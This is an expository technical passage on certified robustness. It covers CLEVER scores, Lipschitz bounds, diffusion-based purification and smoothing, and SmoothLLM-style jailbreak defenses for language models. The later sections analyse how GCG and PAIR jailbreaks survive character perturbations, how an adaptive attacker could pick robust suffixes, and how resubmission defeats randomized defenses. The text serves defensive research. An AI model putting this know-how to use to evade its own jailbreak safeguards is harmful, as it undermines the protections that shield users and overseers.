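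The score is the margin divided by the estimate of $L$, so any error in the estimate changes the score. If the true $L$ is 6 and the estimate is 2, a margin of 3 yields a score of 1.5 instead of 0.5, and an attack of size 0.6 may succeed even though it is well within the supposed safe distance.

### Why sampling suits votes better than slopes

Brau and colleagues show that the smoothing radius is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is the winning class's vote share $p_A$ rescaled to $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying network. Dividing the margin by $1/\sigma$ gives the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because smoothing's Lipschitz constant is known exactly, only the margin has to be estimated, whereas CLEVER computes the margin exactly and estimates the constant.

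A confidence bound can allow for sampling error in a vote share because a vote share is an average, but a maximum may lie in a region so small that no sample hits it. After CLEVER's 512,000 samples, one can be 99.9 percent confident that slopes steeper than the steepest one observed fill less than 0.0014 percent of the ball, though an attacker needs only one point in that region.

The samples also lie far from the image. Weng and colleagues drew them uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so fewer than one in a trillion of these points falls within 4.95 of the center. The average scores on CIFAR-10 were below 0.7. The estimate therefore comes almost entirely from pictures altered much more than those the score covers.

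### Scores larger than successful attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the sizes of successful attacks on the same images. They describe the score as smaller in most cases, but their results include clear exceptions. This table gives averages in $\ell_2$ distance for attacks that aimed at the second most likely class:

| Network | Successful attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.13 | 1.38 |
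| Convolutional with bounded units, MNIST | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.29 | 0.23 |

In the first three rows, the average score exceeds the average attack distortion, so the score was certainly too high for some images. Averages can also hide errors. On Inception-v3, the average score is below the average attack distortion, but the score exceeded the distortion of a successful attack for 15 percent of images, and for 25 percent when the attack aimed at the least likely class. On the other two ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4 percent. A stronger attack could only increase these percentages. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small.

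They also found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500, which saves considerable time because one batch took 8.9 seconds on Inception-v3. They suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing. A stable score means that more sampling turned up nothing much steeper, but steeper points may still exist.

### Goodfellow's counterexample

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker, as in seven of the nine image defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that masking also makes CLEVER scores too high.

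His example takes any vulnerable network and first rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. This rounding is a staircase function with flat steps, so the gradient at a randomly chosen point is exactly zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and returns the highest possible score. But ordinary image files already store pixel values as multiples of 1/255, so the rounding doesn't change them, and the network still misclassifies any adversarial image saved in such a file.

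A staircase function has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The new function has a finite $L$, and if the ramps are thin enough, random points almost never land on one.

The ramps have to be extremely thin for CLEVER to miss them. Its 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 picture contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, and a single value on a ramp would reveal a huge slope. If each ramp takes up one part in 100 billion of a step, there is about a 98 percent chance that none of the values falls on a ramp. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration take up a fifth of each step, which would not work on a picture of this size because about 600 of its 3,072 pixels would be on a ramp in every sample. His argument needs only one width that works, however, such as the thinner one above.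 The theorem remains true for the ramp model, whose real $L$ is so large that the certified radius is almost zero, but CLEVER would most likely return 5.

Goodfellow added that no real program meets the theorem's condition exactly, because limited numerical precision makes every function on a computer either stay constant or change in small jumps. Rounding can also turn a very small gradient into zero, and CLEVER then returns a high score without warning. He cautioned that an estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

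### The reply

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) answered that the score is a tool for designers, who know how their own model processes an image. A designer can handle the staircase as attackers do, by using BPDA to ignore the rounding step when computing gradients. The paper adds that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that its many random samples are likely to reach beyond a small region where gradients are masked.

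Weng and colleagues tested the repair on 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network, with two kinds of masking. One reduced each color value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. For the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with reduced colors and 0.115 with JPEG. Masking no longer raised the score, and they concluded that their results "remedy the concerns."

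They do so for a masking layer that the designer knows about and can replace with a good substitute. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user finds and removes the staircase. The reply does not test the ramp version. Weng and colleagues expect reasonable scores "unless backpropagation fails," but on a ramp model backpropagation correctly returns zero, so a designer who is unaware of the ramps gets no warning.

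The repair also changes what the score measures. The score now estimates the slope of only the network that follows the rounding step, while an attacker's input passes through both. When 8-bit colors become 3-bit colors, a value of 31 becomes 0 and a value of 32 stays 32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 0.004 can move the network's input by 0.125, more than the average score of 0.102. The theorem about the network alone does not cover such a jump.

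The same paper proposes a second-order score. It uses the exact gradient at the image and estimates only the maximum curvature nearby, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. With a margin $\gamma$, a gradient of length $b$ and a maximum curvature $a$, the radius is

$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

This is a valid guarantee if $a$ is the true maximum, but the method again estimates it from samples. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two scores averaged 0.024 and 0.026 for the second most likely class.

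Goodfellow proved that a high CLEVER score does not imply robustness, even for the kind of function the score is meant for. He ran no experiments and did not show that the score is misleading on ordinary networks, although the original Inception-v3 results suggest that it sometimes is. Weng and colleagues showed that careful design can keep known gradient masking from inflating the score. Although the only lower bound the score guarantees is zero, it can still help to compare models or suggest that a stronger attack exists.

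Descriptions of the score easily lose the distinction between an estimated bound and an exact one. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library that includes CLEVER, introduces the score as an estimate of a lower bound, but says in the same sentence that any smaller change to the input leaves the classifier's prediction the same, which is true only of the exact bound.

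### Bounds that err on the safe side

A sound method may overestimate $L$ but must never underestimate it. The simplest one multiplies the layers' constants together. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 4 have an overall constant of at most 24. The true constant is usually much lower, because the input that one layer stretches most rarely comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

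In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) found that the product was roughly ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, far too large for a useful radius. They therefore trained networks to keep the product small, which reduced it to 15.8 and gave a certified accuracy of 58.4 percent at a radius of 0.14. Randomized smoothing reached 64.2 percent, but took about ten hours to certify the whole test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the product bound.

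This approach can also overstate robustness if the spectral norm is computed with a shortcut. Programs often find the norm with the power method, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector until the vector points in the most stretched direction. Stopping early gives a norm that is too low, which inflates the certified radius, as an underestimate in CLEVER does. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 10 and leaves another unchanged, a poor starting vector gives 1.41, and one more round gives 9.95. Leino and colleagues accept this error during training but require the method to converge before certification.

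Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For the same matrix it gives 10.05 and then 10.0003, so stopping early only makes the radius smaller. They also wrote a machine-checked proof of their program. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, their program certified 95.74 percent of test images, only slightly fewer than the 95.76 percent certified by Leino and colleagues' unverified program. However, computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took hours.

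The proof was useful because the earlier program had a bug. Tobler and colleagues found that it computed far too small an $L$ for models with certain small weights. They prepared an ordinary MNIST network to trigger the bug, and the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

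### Sound Lipschitz methods in 2025 and 2026

For networks not trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, researchers are looking for tighter bounds that take a reasonable amount of computation. The tightest methods solve a large optimization problem, which becomes too slow as networks grow. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive formulas that avoid solving it and improve on the best earlier method of this kind. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a verifier that analyzes each image separately. On some benchmarks, it outperforms strong verifiers that split the problem into many cases, though it does no splitting itself.

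The other approach is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, because the difference between two class scores can change $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast as the full list of scores. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. On CIFAR-10, with extra computer-generated training images, the networks reached a certified accuracy of 81.7 percent at a radius of 0.14. On ImageNet, they reached 41.2 percent at the same radius and 22.4 percent at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier had already reached 49 percent at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, though its guarantee is statistical and each certificate takes far longer to compute.

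Each layer's constant must still be 1 in the finished weights. Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit number format and approximate the updates that keep each constant at 1, with an exact correction once per pass over the data. Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. If the constant of each of 32 layers exceeded 1 by 0.4 percent, the product would be about 14 percent too high. Computing an upper bound on the constant of each finished layer, as Tobler and colleagues do, would account for such errors.

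These methods do not yet work well on the transformers behind language models. Brau and colleagues explain that the slope of a standard attention layer, which lets each token draw on the others, has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Researchers have built modified versions with such a limit, but according to the tutorial, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

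## Cleaning an image once instead of voting over noisy copies

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, or it can clean an existing image. Two kinds of defense use it for cleaning. Denoised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an image, cleans and classifies each one, takes a vote, and certifies the result. DiffPure adds noise once, then cleans and classifies the image, but does not certify the answer.

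DiffPure has a separate history from the certified method, though it looks like a cut-down version of it. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced the certified method in *Denoised Smoothing*, using denoisers they had trained themselves. Nie, Guo and colleagues (May 2022) presented DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* as an improvement on earlier defenses that cleaned images with other generative models. A month later, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in the certified method and described DiffPure's results as "orthogonal" to their own.

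### Denoised smoothing

The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, but it gives a useful certified radius only if the classifier recognizes noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do not. When Salman and colleagues applied smoothing directly to an ordinary ImageNet network, they could certify only 4 percent of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Putting a denoiser in front of the network and smoothing the two as one classifier raised the figure to 33 percent. The figure was 31 percent when they trained the denoiser without access to the network, as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service would have to.

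The denoiser has to remove only the random noise that the defender added, not the attack. If it removes that noise poorly, the votes agree less and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains sound.

Carlini and colleagues process each copy as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step $t$ at which the model expects the same proportion of noise, given by $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, and multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to match the model's scale. The number $\alpha_t$ falls as the model's noise increases.
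3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and record the vote.

The proof applies to the final count, which gives the radius through Cohen and colleagues' formula. Running the diffusion model once is much faster than the usual gradual process. It also gave more accurate labels, because the gradual process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to invent details. (A multi-step method without fresh noise did better still, but needed 35 runs of the model per copy.)

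With 10,000 copies per image, they certified 71.1 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies and a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, they certified 65.5 percent at the same radius. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies per second on an A100 graphics processor, so certifying an image took about two minutes.

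### DiffPure and its theorems

DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise. It then removes the noise in many small steps (100 in the CIFAR-10 experiments) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved two theorems about this process. The first shows that adding noise brings the overall distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images. The second limits the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$. With high probability,

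$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\,C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s.$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma$ grows with the amount of added noise, $C_\delta$ depends on the image size and the allowed failure probability, and $C_s$ bounds the output of the diffusion model. The label does not appear in either theorem. The second theorem does not show that purification removes any of the attack, because its bound is smallest when the defender adds no noise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the middle term of the bound alone exceeds 13 at DiffPure's CIFAR-10 settings, while the attacks in the main test have an $\ell_2$ size of at most 1.74.

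DiffPure is slow even though it cleans the image only once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured 5.3 seconds to purify one CIFAR-10 image on an A100 in *DiffBreak*, their study of attacks on diffusion purifiers and toolkit for running them. In that time, Carlini and colleagues' system could process more than 4,000 noisy copies in large batches. If all 4,000 received the same label, the system would certify a radius of about 0.7 at a noise level of 0.25.

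### What smoothing can prove about a single run

Cohen and colleagues' theorem also covers classifiers that make random choices, so it applies to DiffPure's probability of giving the right answer. DiffPure's noise level at the CIFAR-10 settings is about 0.17. If it classifies an unaltered picture correctly in 99 percent of runs, it must still be right in at least 80 percent after any change of $\ell_2$ size 0.25, and in at least 27 percent after any change of size 0.5. DiffPure's probability of being right therefore has a guaranteed minimum under very small changes, although establishing that minimum for a picture would require thousands of runs.

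The theorem guarantees almost nothing against the attacks in DiffPure's main test, which may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 picture, such a change can have an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, ten times the noise level. At that size, noisy copies of the original hardly overlap with noisy copies of the attacked picture.

The same conversion shows why DiffPure's test results can't be compared with the certified figures. A certificate for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers all $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on a 224×224 ImageNet image.

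Some later purifiers lack even the small floor. Guided purifiers such as GDMP use the attacked image again while removing the noise, so the classifier's input no longer depends on the noisy copy alone. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each image, which creates the same difficulty as Alfarra and colleagues' method.

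### The original result and later tests

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure more thoroughly than many designers test their defenses. They ran AutoAttack on the complete system, averaged gradients over 20 random draws, and reported the lower accuracy from two versions of the attack. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation bound of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64 percent accuracy, compared with 65.24 percent for the best adversarially trained network of the same type without extra training data.

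The first major re-evaluation came from Lee and Kim (2023) in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They used better gradients and plain projected gradient descent, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, and measured 46.84 percent. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83 percent for DiffPure with a larger classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29 percent. Kassis and colleagues corrected further errors in the gradients and also changed how they scored the defense. All the figures in this table are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255:

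| Test | Classifier | An image counts as robust if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | One run is correct | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | One run is correct | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | One run is correct | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | All 20 final runs are correct | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | All 10 runs are correct after every attack step | 17.19% |
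| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | The majority of 128 runs is correct after every attack step | 47.72% |

Kassis and colleagues used only 256 pictures, so each of their figures has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93 percent robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier and a bound of 4/255. Lee and Kim's attack, which ran for only 20 steps on this dataset, lowered that only slightly, to 38.71 percent. For WideResNet-50-2, Nie and colleagues reported 44.39 percent. Kassis and colleagues measured 12.11 percent when one wrong answer in eight runs counted as a failure, and 29.69 percent when they took a majority vote of the eight.

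### Why the first tests were too favorable

The main problem was computing the gradient exactly, which normally requires storing every intermediate result. For 100 runs of a diffusion model, that takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing and instead reconstructs the intermediate results by solving a second equation from the output back to the input. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the computed gradient wrong.

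Lee and Kim instead calculated gradients through a shortened process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full defense. Under the same type of attack, the defense's accuracy was 74.38 percent when the gradients were calculated with the adjoint method and 46.84 percent when they were calculated through the shortened process.

BPDA, which ignores the purifier when calculating gradients, was even less effective, leaving DiffPure with 81.45 percent in their tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA's assumption that the defense leaves an image nearly unchanged. That assumption holds for JPEG compression and simple filters, but a diffusion purifier substantially changes even a clean image.

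A third approach, checkpointing, stores only the image after each step and recalculates the rest when needed. It should give exact gradients, but Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in the existing programs. In one case, the purifier and the gradient calculation rounded the time variable differently, and the discrepancy grew over 100 steps until the error on a test image was as large as the gradient. An earlier evaluation with checkpointing gave DiffPure 62.11 percent, compared with 48.05 percent for the corrected program.

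The number of random draws also matters, because averaging over too few gives a noisy gradient. Nie and colleagues chose 20 draws after finding that more did not lower accuracy. But averaging removes only random errors, so they could not have detected a systematic error in the adjoint gradients this way. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that the estimates kept improving up to about 64 draws.

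Researchers disagree about whether averaging itself weakens the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that it does, and their attack instead concentrates on the purification runs that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues repeated this attack with corrected gradients. Against a majority vote of ten DiffPure runs, it left 38.28 percent accuracy, compared with 39.45 percent for the ordinary attack, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, it did clearly worse than the ordinary attack. The disagreement may therefore have come mostly from faulty gradients.

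Single-run scoring made DiffPure look robust on images that it often misclassified. If each attacked image has a 10 percent chance of being misclassified in any run, accuracy is 90 percent with one run per image, but only 35 percent of images are classified correctly in all ten of ten runs. Wang and colleagues defend the stricter scoring because an attacker can resubmit an image. That assumption is realistic for a spam filter that accepts unlimited attempts, but less realistic for a system that blocks a user after one failure. Kassis and colleagues' strictest test is harsher than one with ten attempts in total, because it allowed ten runs after each of up to 100 attack steps.

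Lee and Kim's single-run result is close to Kassis and colleagues', which suggests that better gradients account for most of the fall from 70 to about 47 percent. The lower figures also reflect stricter scoring.

### Repairs and replies

Lee and Kim proposed a fix along with their attack. They purify the image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later, and combine ten such runs. This kept 55.82 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine points more than DiffPure. They had to attack it through a shortened process, so the figure may still be too high. Adversarially trained networks kept about 65 percent in the same comparison. Lee and Kim also found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy, in one case from 69.03 to 58.24 percent. Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement.

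Other repairs retrain the diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes DiffPure's robustness mainly to its randomness and proposes training the diffusion model on attacked images so it learns to remove attacks. *ADBM* trains a model to go directly from a noisy attacked image to a clean one.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67 percent accuracy, but standard software omits the gradient through the guide. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78 percent for a majority vote of 128, and to 2.73 percent when a single wrong answer counted as a failure.

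Kassis and colleagues recommend the majority vote for DiffPure too, which makes it similar to denoised smoothing. They don't give a guarantee for the vote, but one could be calculated for plain DiffPure. If a separate small batch chose the label and 128 further runs all agreed with it, the certified $\ell_2$ radius would be about 0.28, with a failure probability of 0.1 percent. Running DiffPure 128 times took 26.5 seconds.

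They also broke the vote with a different kind of attack, which alters broad areas of a picture smoothly and limits the change by visual similarity instead of pixel distance. It cut accuracy to about 3 percent on CIFAR-10 with a 128-run vote, and to zero on ImageNet with an eight-run vote. *TARO* (2026) reports zero accuracy under this attack for both a version of DiffPure and one-step denoising, and considerably better results for its own purifier.

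One-step denoising is also the cleaning step in Carlini and colleagues' certified system. The attack can exceed the certified $\ell_2$ radius, so it does not contradict their certificate. Kassis and colleagues see this as a weakness of certificates, which do not cover changes that are larger than the radius but still hard for a person to notice. They are right, but DiffPure has no proved protection against these changes either.

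### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the best certified results yet for denoised smoothing with diffusion models. It addresses the errors caused when the denoiser misjudges the noise in an image. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' 2022 method has a certified accuracy of 54.3 percent, still far above the 22.4 percent of Hu and colleagues' deterministic networks, though its guarantee is statistical and it takes far more computation.

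In Kassis and colleagues' corrected tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, the most favorable figures are 48.05 percent for a single run and 47.72 percent for a vote over 128 runs. Both are only upper bounds on robustness.

Accurate testing still takes a lot of computation. In a small experiment, *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier at 16 images per day on each A100 and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1 percent. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to calculate exact gradients with less memory. Some designers still use approximations. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, tests its purifier with BPDA because full gradients need too much computation.

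A defense may also score high because the attacker in the test knew nothing about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests a purifier that protects AI agents that read web pages. Against such an attacker, the purifier kept 87.5 percent accuracy on 60 test cases. In the same paper, an attacker who knew the defense reduced accuracy from 40.0 to 8.3 percent when the defense was JPEG compression, and from 39.6 to 12.1 percent when it was simple added noise.

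## Guarantees for language models that rest on a measured premise

Randomized smoothing protects an image classifier by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, does much the same with prompts. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proved a formula for how often the vote stops an attack, but it holds only if the attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. Later researchers measured how often attacks fail after such changes and built that rate into new guarantees.

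### Changed copies and a majority vote

SmoothLLM handles a prompt in three steps:

1. Make $N$ copies, usually no more than 20, and randomly change a share $q$ of the characters in each. A "swap" replaces characters at scattered positions, a "patch" replaces one unbroken run, and an "insert" adds new characters.
2. Let the language model answer every copy, and let a judge program label each answer as jailbroken or not.
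3. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

A tie therefore counts in the defender's favor.

SmoothLLM is based on the observation that the suffixes Greedy Coordinate Gradient finds are brittle. These suffixes worked 98 percent of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model, and about half the time on Llama 2. Randomly changing 10 percent of a suffix's characters could reduce the success rate to below 1 percent. SmoothLLM kept the rate below 1 percent on both models when it used character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt.

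The changes also make harmless prompts harder to read. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5 percent of characters swapped lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4 to 66.1 percent. Patches lowered it to 71.9 percent.

### A premise about the attack

Robey and colleagues call a suffix $k$-unstable if the jailbreak works when fewer than $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed and fails otherwise. They describe $k$-instability as a simplifying assumption that their measurements support.

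Suppose a prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and each copy gets new random characters at $M$ positions. The attack fails on a copy if at least $k$ suffix characters change, which happens with probability

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \ge k} h_i\,\beta_i, \qquad h_i = \binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\binom{m_S}{i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the chance that exactly $i$ of the positions fall in the suffix, and $\beta_i$ is the chance that at least $k$ of those $i$ new characters differ from the old ones. (The June 2024 version of *SmoothLLM* prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs. For one change to a four-character prompt with a two-character suffix, the printed version gives a 1 in 4 chance of hitting the suffix instead of 1 in 2. At SmoothLLM's usual settings, the slip understates the defense.)

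The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of 96. If SmoothLLM redraws 5 percent of the characters, or eight of them, from an alphabet of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Changes that break the attack ($k$) | Chance that it fails on one copy ($\alpha$) | Chance that a 10-copy vote stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.9% | Under 0.01% |

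All three rows use the same defense and differ only in the assumption about the attack. Redrawing 10 percent of the characters would raise $\alpha$ in the last row to roughly 80 percent, but it would also degrade harmless prompts further.

A defender can't determine $k$ from an incoming prompt, or even tell which characters belong to a suffix. The attacker chooses the suffix and can look for one that still works after more changes. Without the premise, SmoothLLM's worst-case lower bound is zero.

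Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, and they measure the vote share on the image itself, so they need no such premise. Robey and colleagues start from an attacked prompt and assume how the attack will behave. SmoothLLM can use so few copies because it takes $\alpha$ as given instead of estimating it.

A text certificate can hold without a premise about the attack. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) derives a certified radius, counted in token edits, from the way it samples the prompt. Each sampled copy keeps only a few randomly chosen tokens, and the copies vote on a label. If copies keep 10 tokens out of 100 and an attacker replaces five, about 58 percent of copies contain none of the replaced tokens. The attacker can then influence at most 42 percent of the votes, so a label with 93 percent of them keeps its majority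 whatever the five tokens are. However, the model has to recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its words.

### What the vote adds

Once $\alpha$ is known, the rest is coin-flipping. The attack gets through only if it works on more than half of the copies. If $j$ is the number of copies on which it works, then

$$\Pr[\text{attack stopped}] = 1 - \sum_{j > N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}.$$

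| Chance that the attack fails on one copy | Stopped with 10 copies | Stopped with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.985% | Over 99.999% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 2.7% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If $\alpha$ is below one half, adding copies in response to a successful attack therefore weakens the defense. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, a single altered copy would stop the attack 40 percent of the time, but a vote over 100 copies almost never would.

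The theorem thus turns a claim about one copy into a claim about the majority. That step is mathematically sound, but the safety comes almost entirely from the premise that $\alpha$ is high.

### From certain failure to a measured rate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise directly. They generated attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna from 500 harmful requests, changed varying numbers of characters, and recorded how often the attacks still worked. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. Success fell quickly with the first few changes and then leveled off above zero. The curve

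$$\text{success}(k) \approx a\,e^{-bk} + c$$

fitted well in every combination they tried. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values were $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$. PAIR generally had a slower decline and a higher floor, because a persuasive story remains persuasive with a few typing errors in it.

They therefore replaced "always fails" with "usually fails". A suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if, when at least $k$ of its characters change, the jailbreak still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance of stopping the attack on one copy is then at least

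$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ of the changes fall in the suffix}].$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero restores the original premise that attacks never survive $k$ changes. This premise is too optimistic for the defender because it makes the guaranteed success rate too high, and allowing for surviving attacks lowers that rate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead call the premise overly conservative.

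Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organization that wants to stop at least 95 percent of attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. The fitted curve drops to 0.05 at 5.49 changes, so the organization sets $k$ to 6. With a prompt of 240 characters, a suffix of 100 and 24 changes per copy, at least six changes fall in the suffix about 98 percent of the time, which gives an $\alpha$ of at least 0.93. They recommend 10 copies. By the vote formula, two copies would stop 99.5 percent of attacks, and 10 would stop all but about 2 in 100,000.

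### What the measured rate covers

That last figure is far too optimistic to rely on, because the 0.05 describes suffixes that existing attacks produced against a model without SmoothLLM. Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that their threat model is non-adaptive and that users should refit the curve for their own model and attacks. An attacker who knows about the defense can average over many altered copies while searching for a suffix, as attackers on randomized image defenses do, and keep the one that survives most often. If that suffix survives six changes 60 percent of the time, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.4, and 10 copies stop it only 37 percent of the time. The organization's value of $\varepsilon$ would then be wrong, even though the theorem would still be true.

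The fitted floor limits the choice of $\varepsilon$ even for old attacks. With swaps, no number of changes brings the curve below 0.013, so an organization can't use an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. With patches, the floor is 0.043 and the curve declines more slowly. Reaching 0.05 would take 28 changes, but a copy in the worked example has only 24, so no certificate is possible at that setting.

A less obvious problem is that the vote formula needs the failure rate for one particular suffix, whereas the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose 95 of 100 suffixes always fail after six changes and the other five always work. The average success rate is 5 percent, as the organization assumed. But those five suffixes win every vote in which enough changes reach the suffix, however many copies the defender uses, so about 5 percent of attacks succeed instead of 2 in 100,000. The defense might still just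 meet the 95 percent target, but it would lose the extra protection that the vote seemed to add. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their framework assumes the changes have fairly independent effects, and that they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

Part of the 1.3 percent floor may be judging error. A common judge for Greedy Coordinate Gradient counts any answer as jailbroken if it lacks phrases such as "I cannot". Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts sometimes led the model to reply that the question made no sense, and this judge counted such replies as successful attacks. If the floor includes such errors, the true $\varepsilon$ for these attacks is lower.

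Even if the 95 percent figure is correct, it applies to each submission separately. As with RandEC, fresh randomness helps an attacker who resubmits a blocked prompt, and 14 attempts give a better than even chance of success.

### A guarantee that requires a high refusal rate

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their system, DR-Smoothing, alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy, for example by correcting spelling, paraphrasing or summarizing, so that the language model receives ordinary text instead of garbled text. The idea comes from denoised smoothing for images.

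The word "guaranteed" refers to a theorem about votes of this kind. To stop an attack with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it is enough that

$$\alpha \ge \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}.$$

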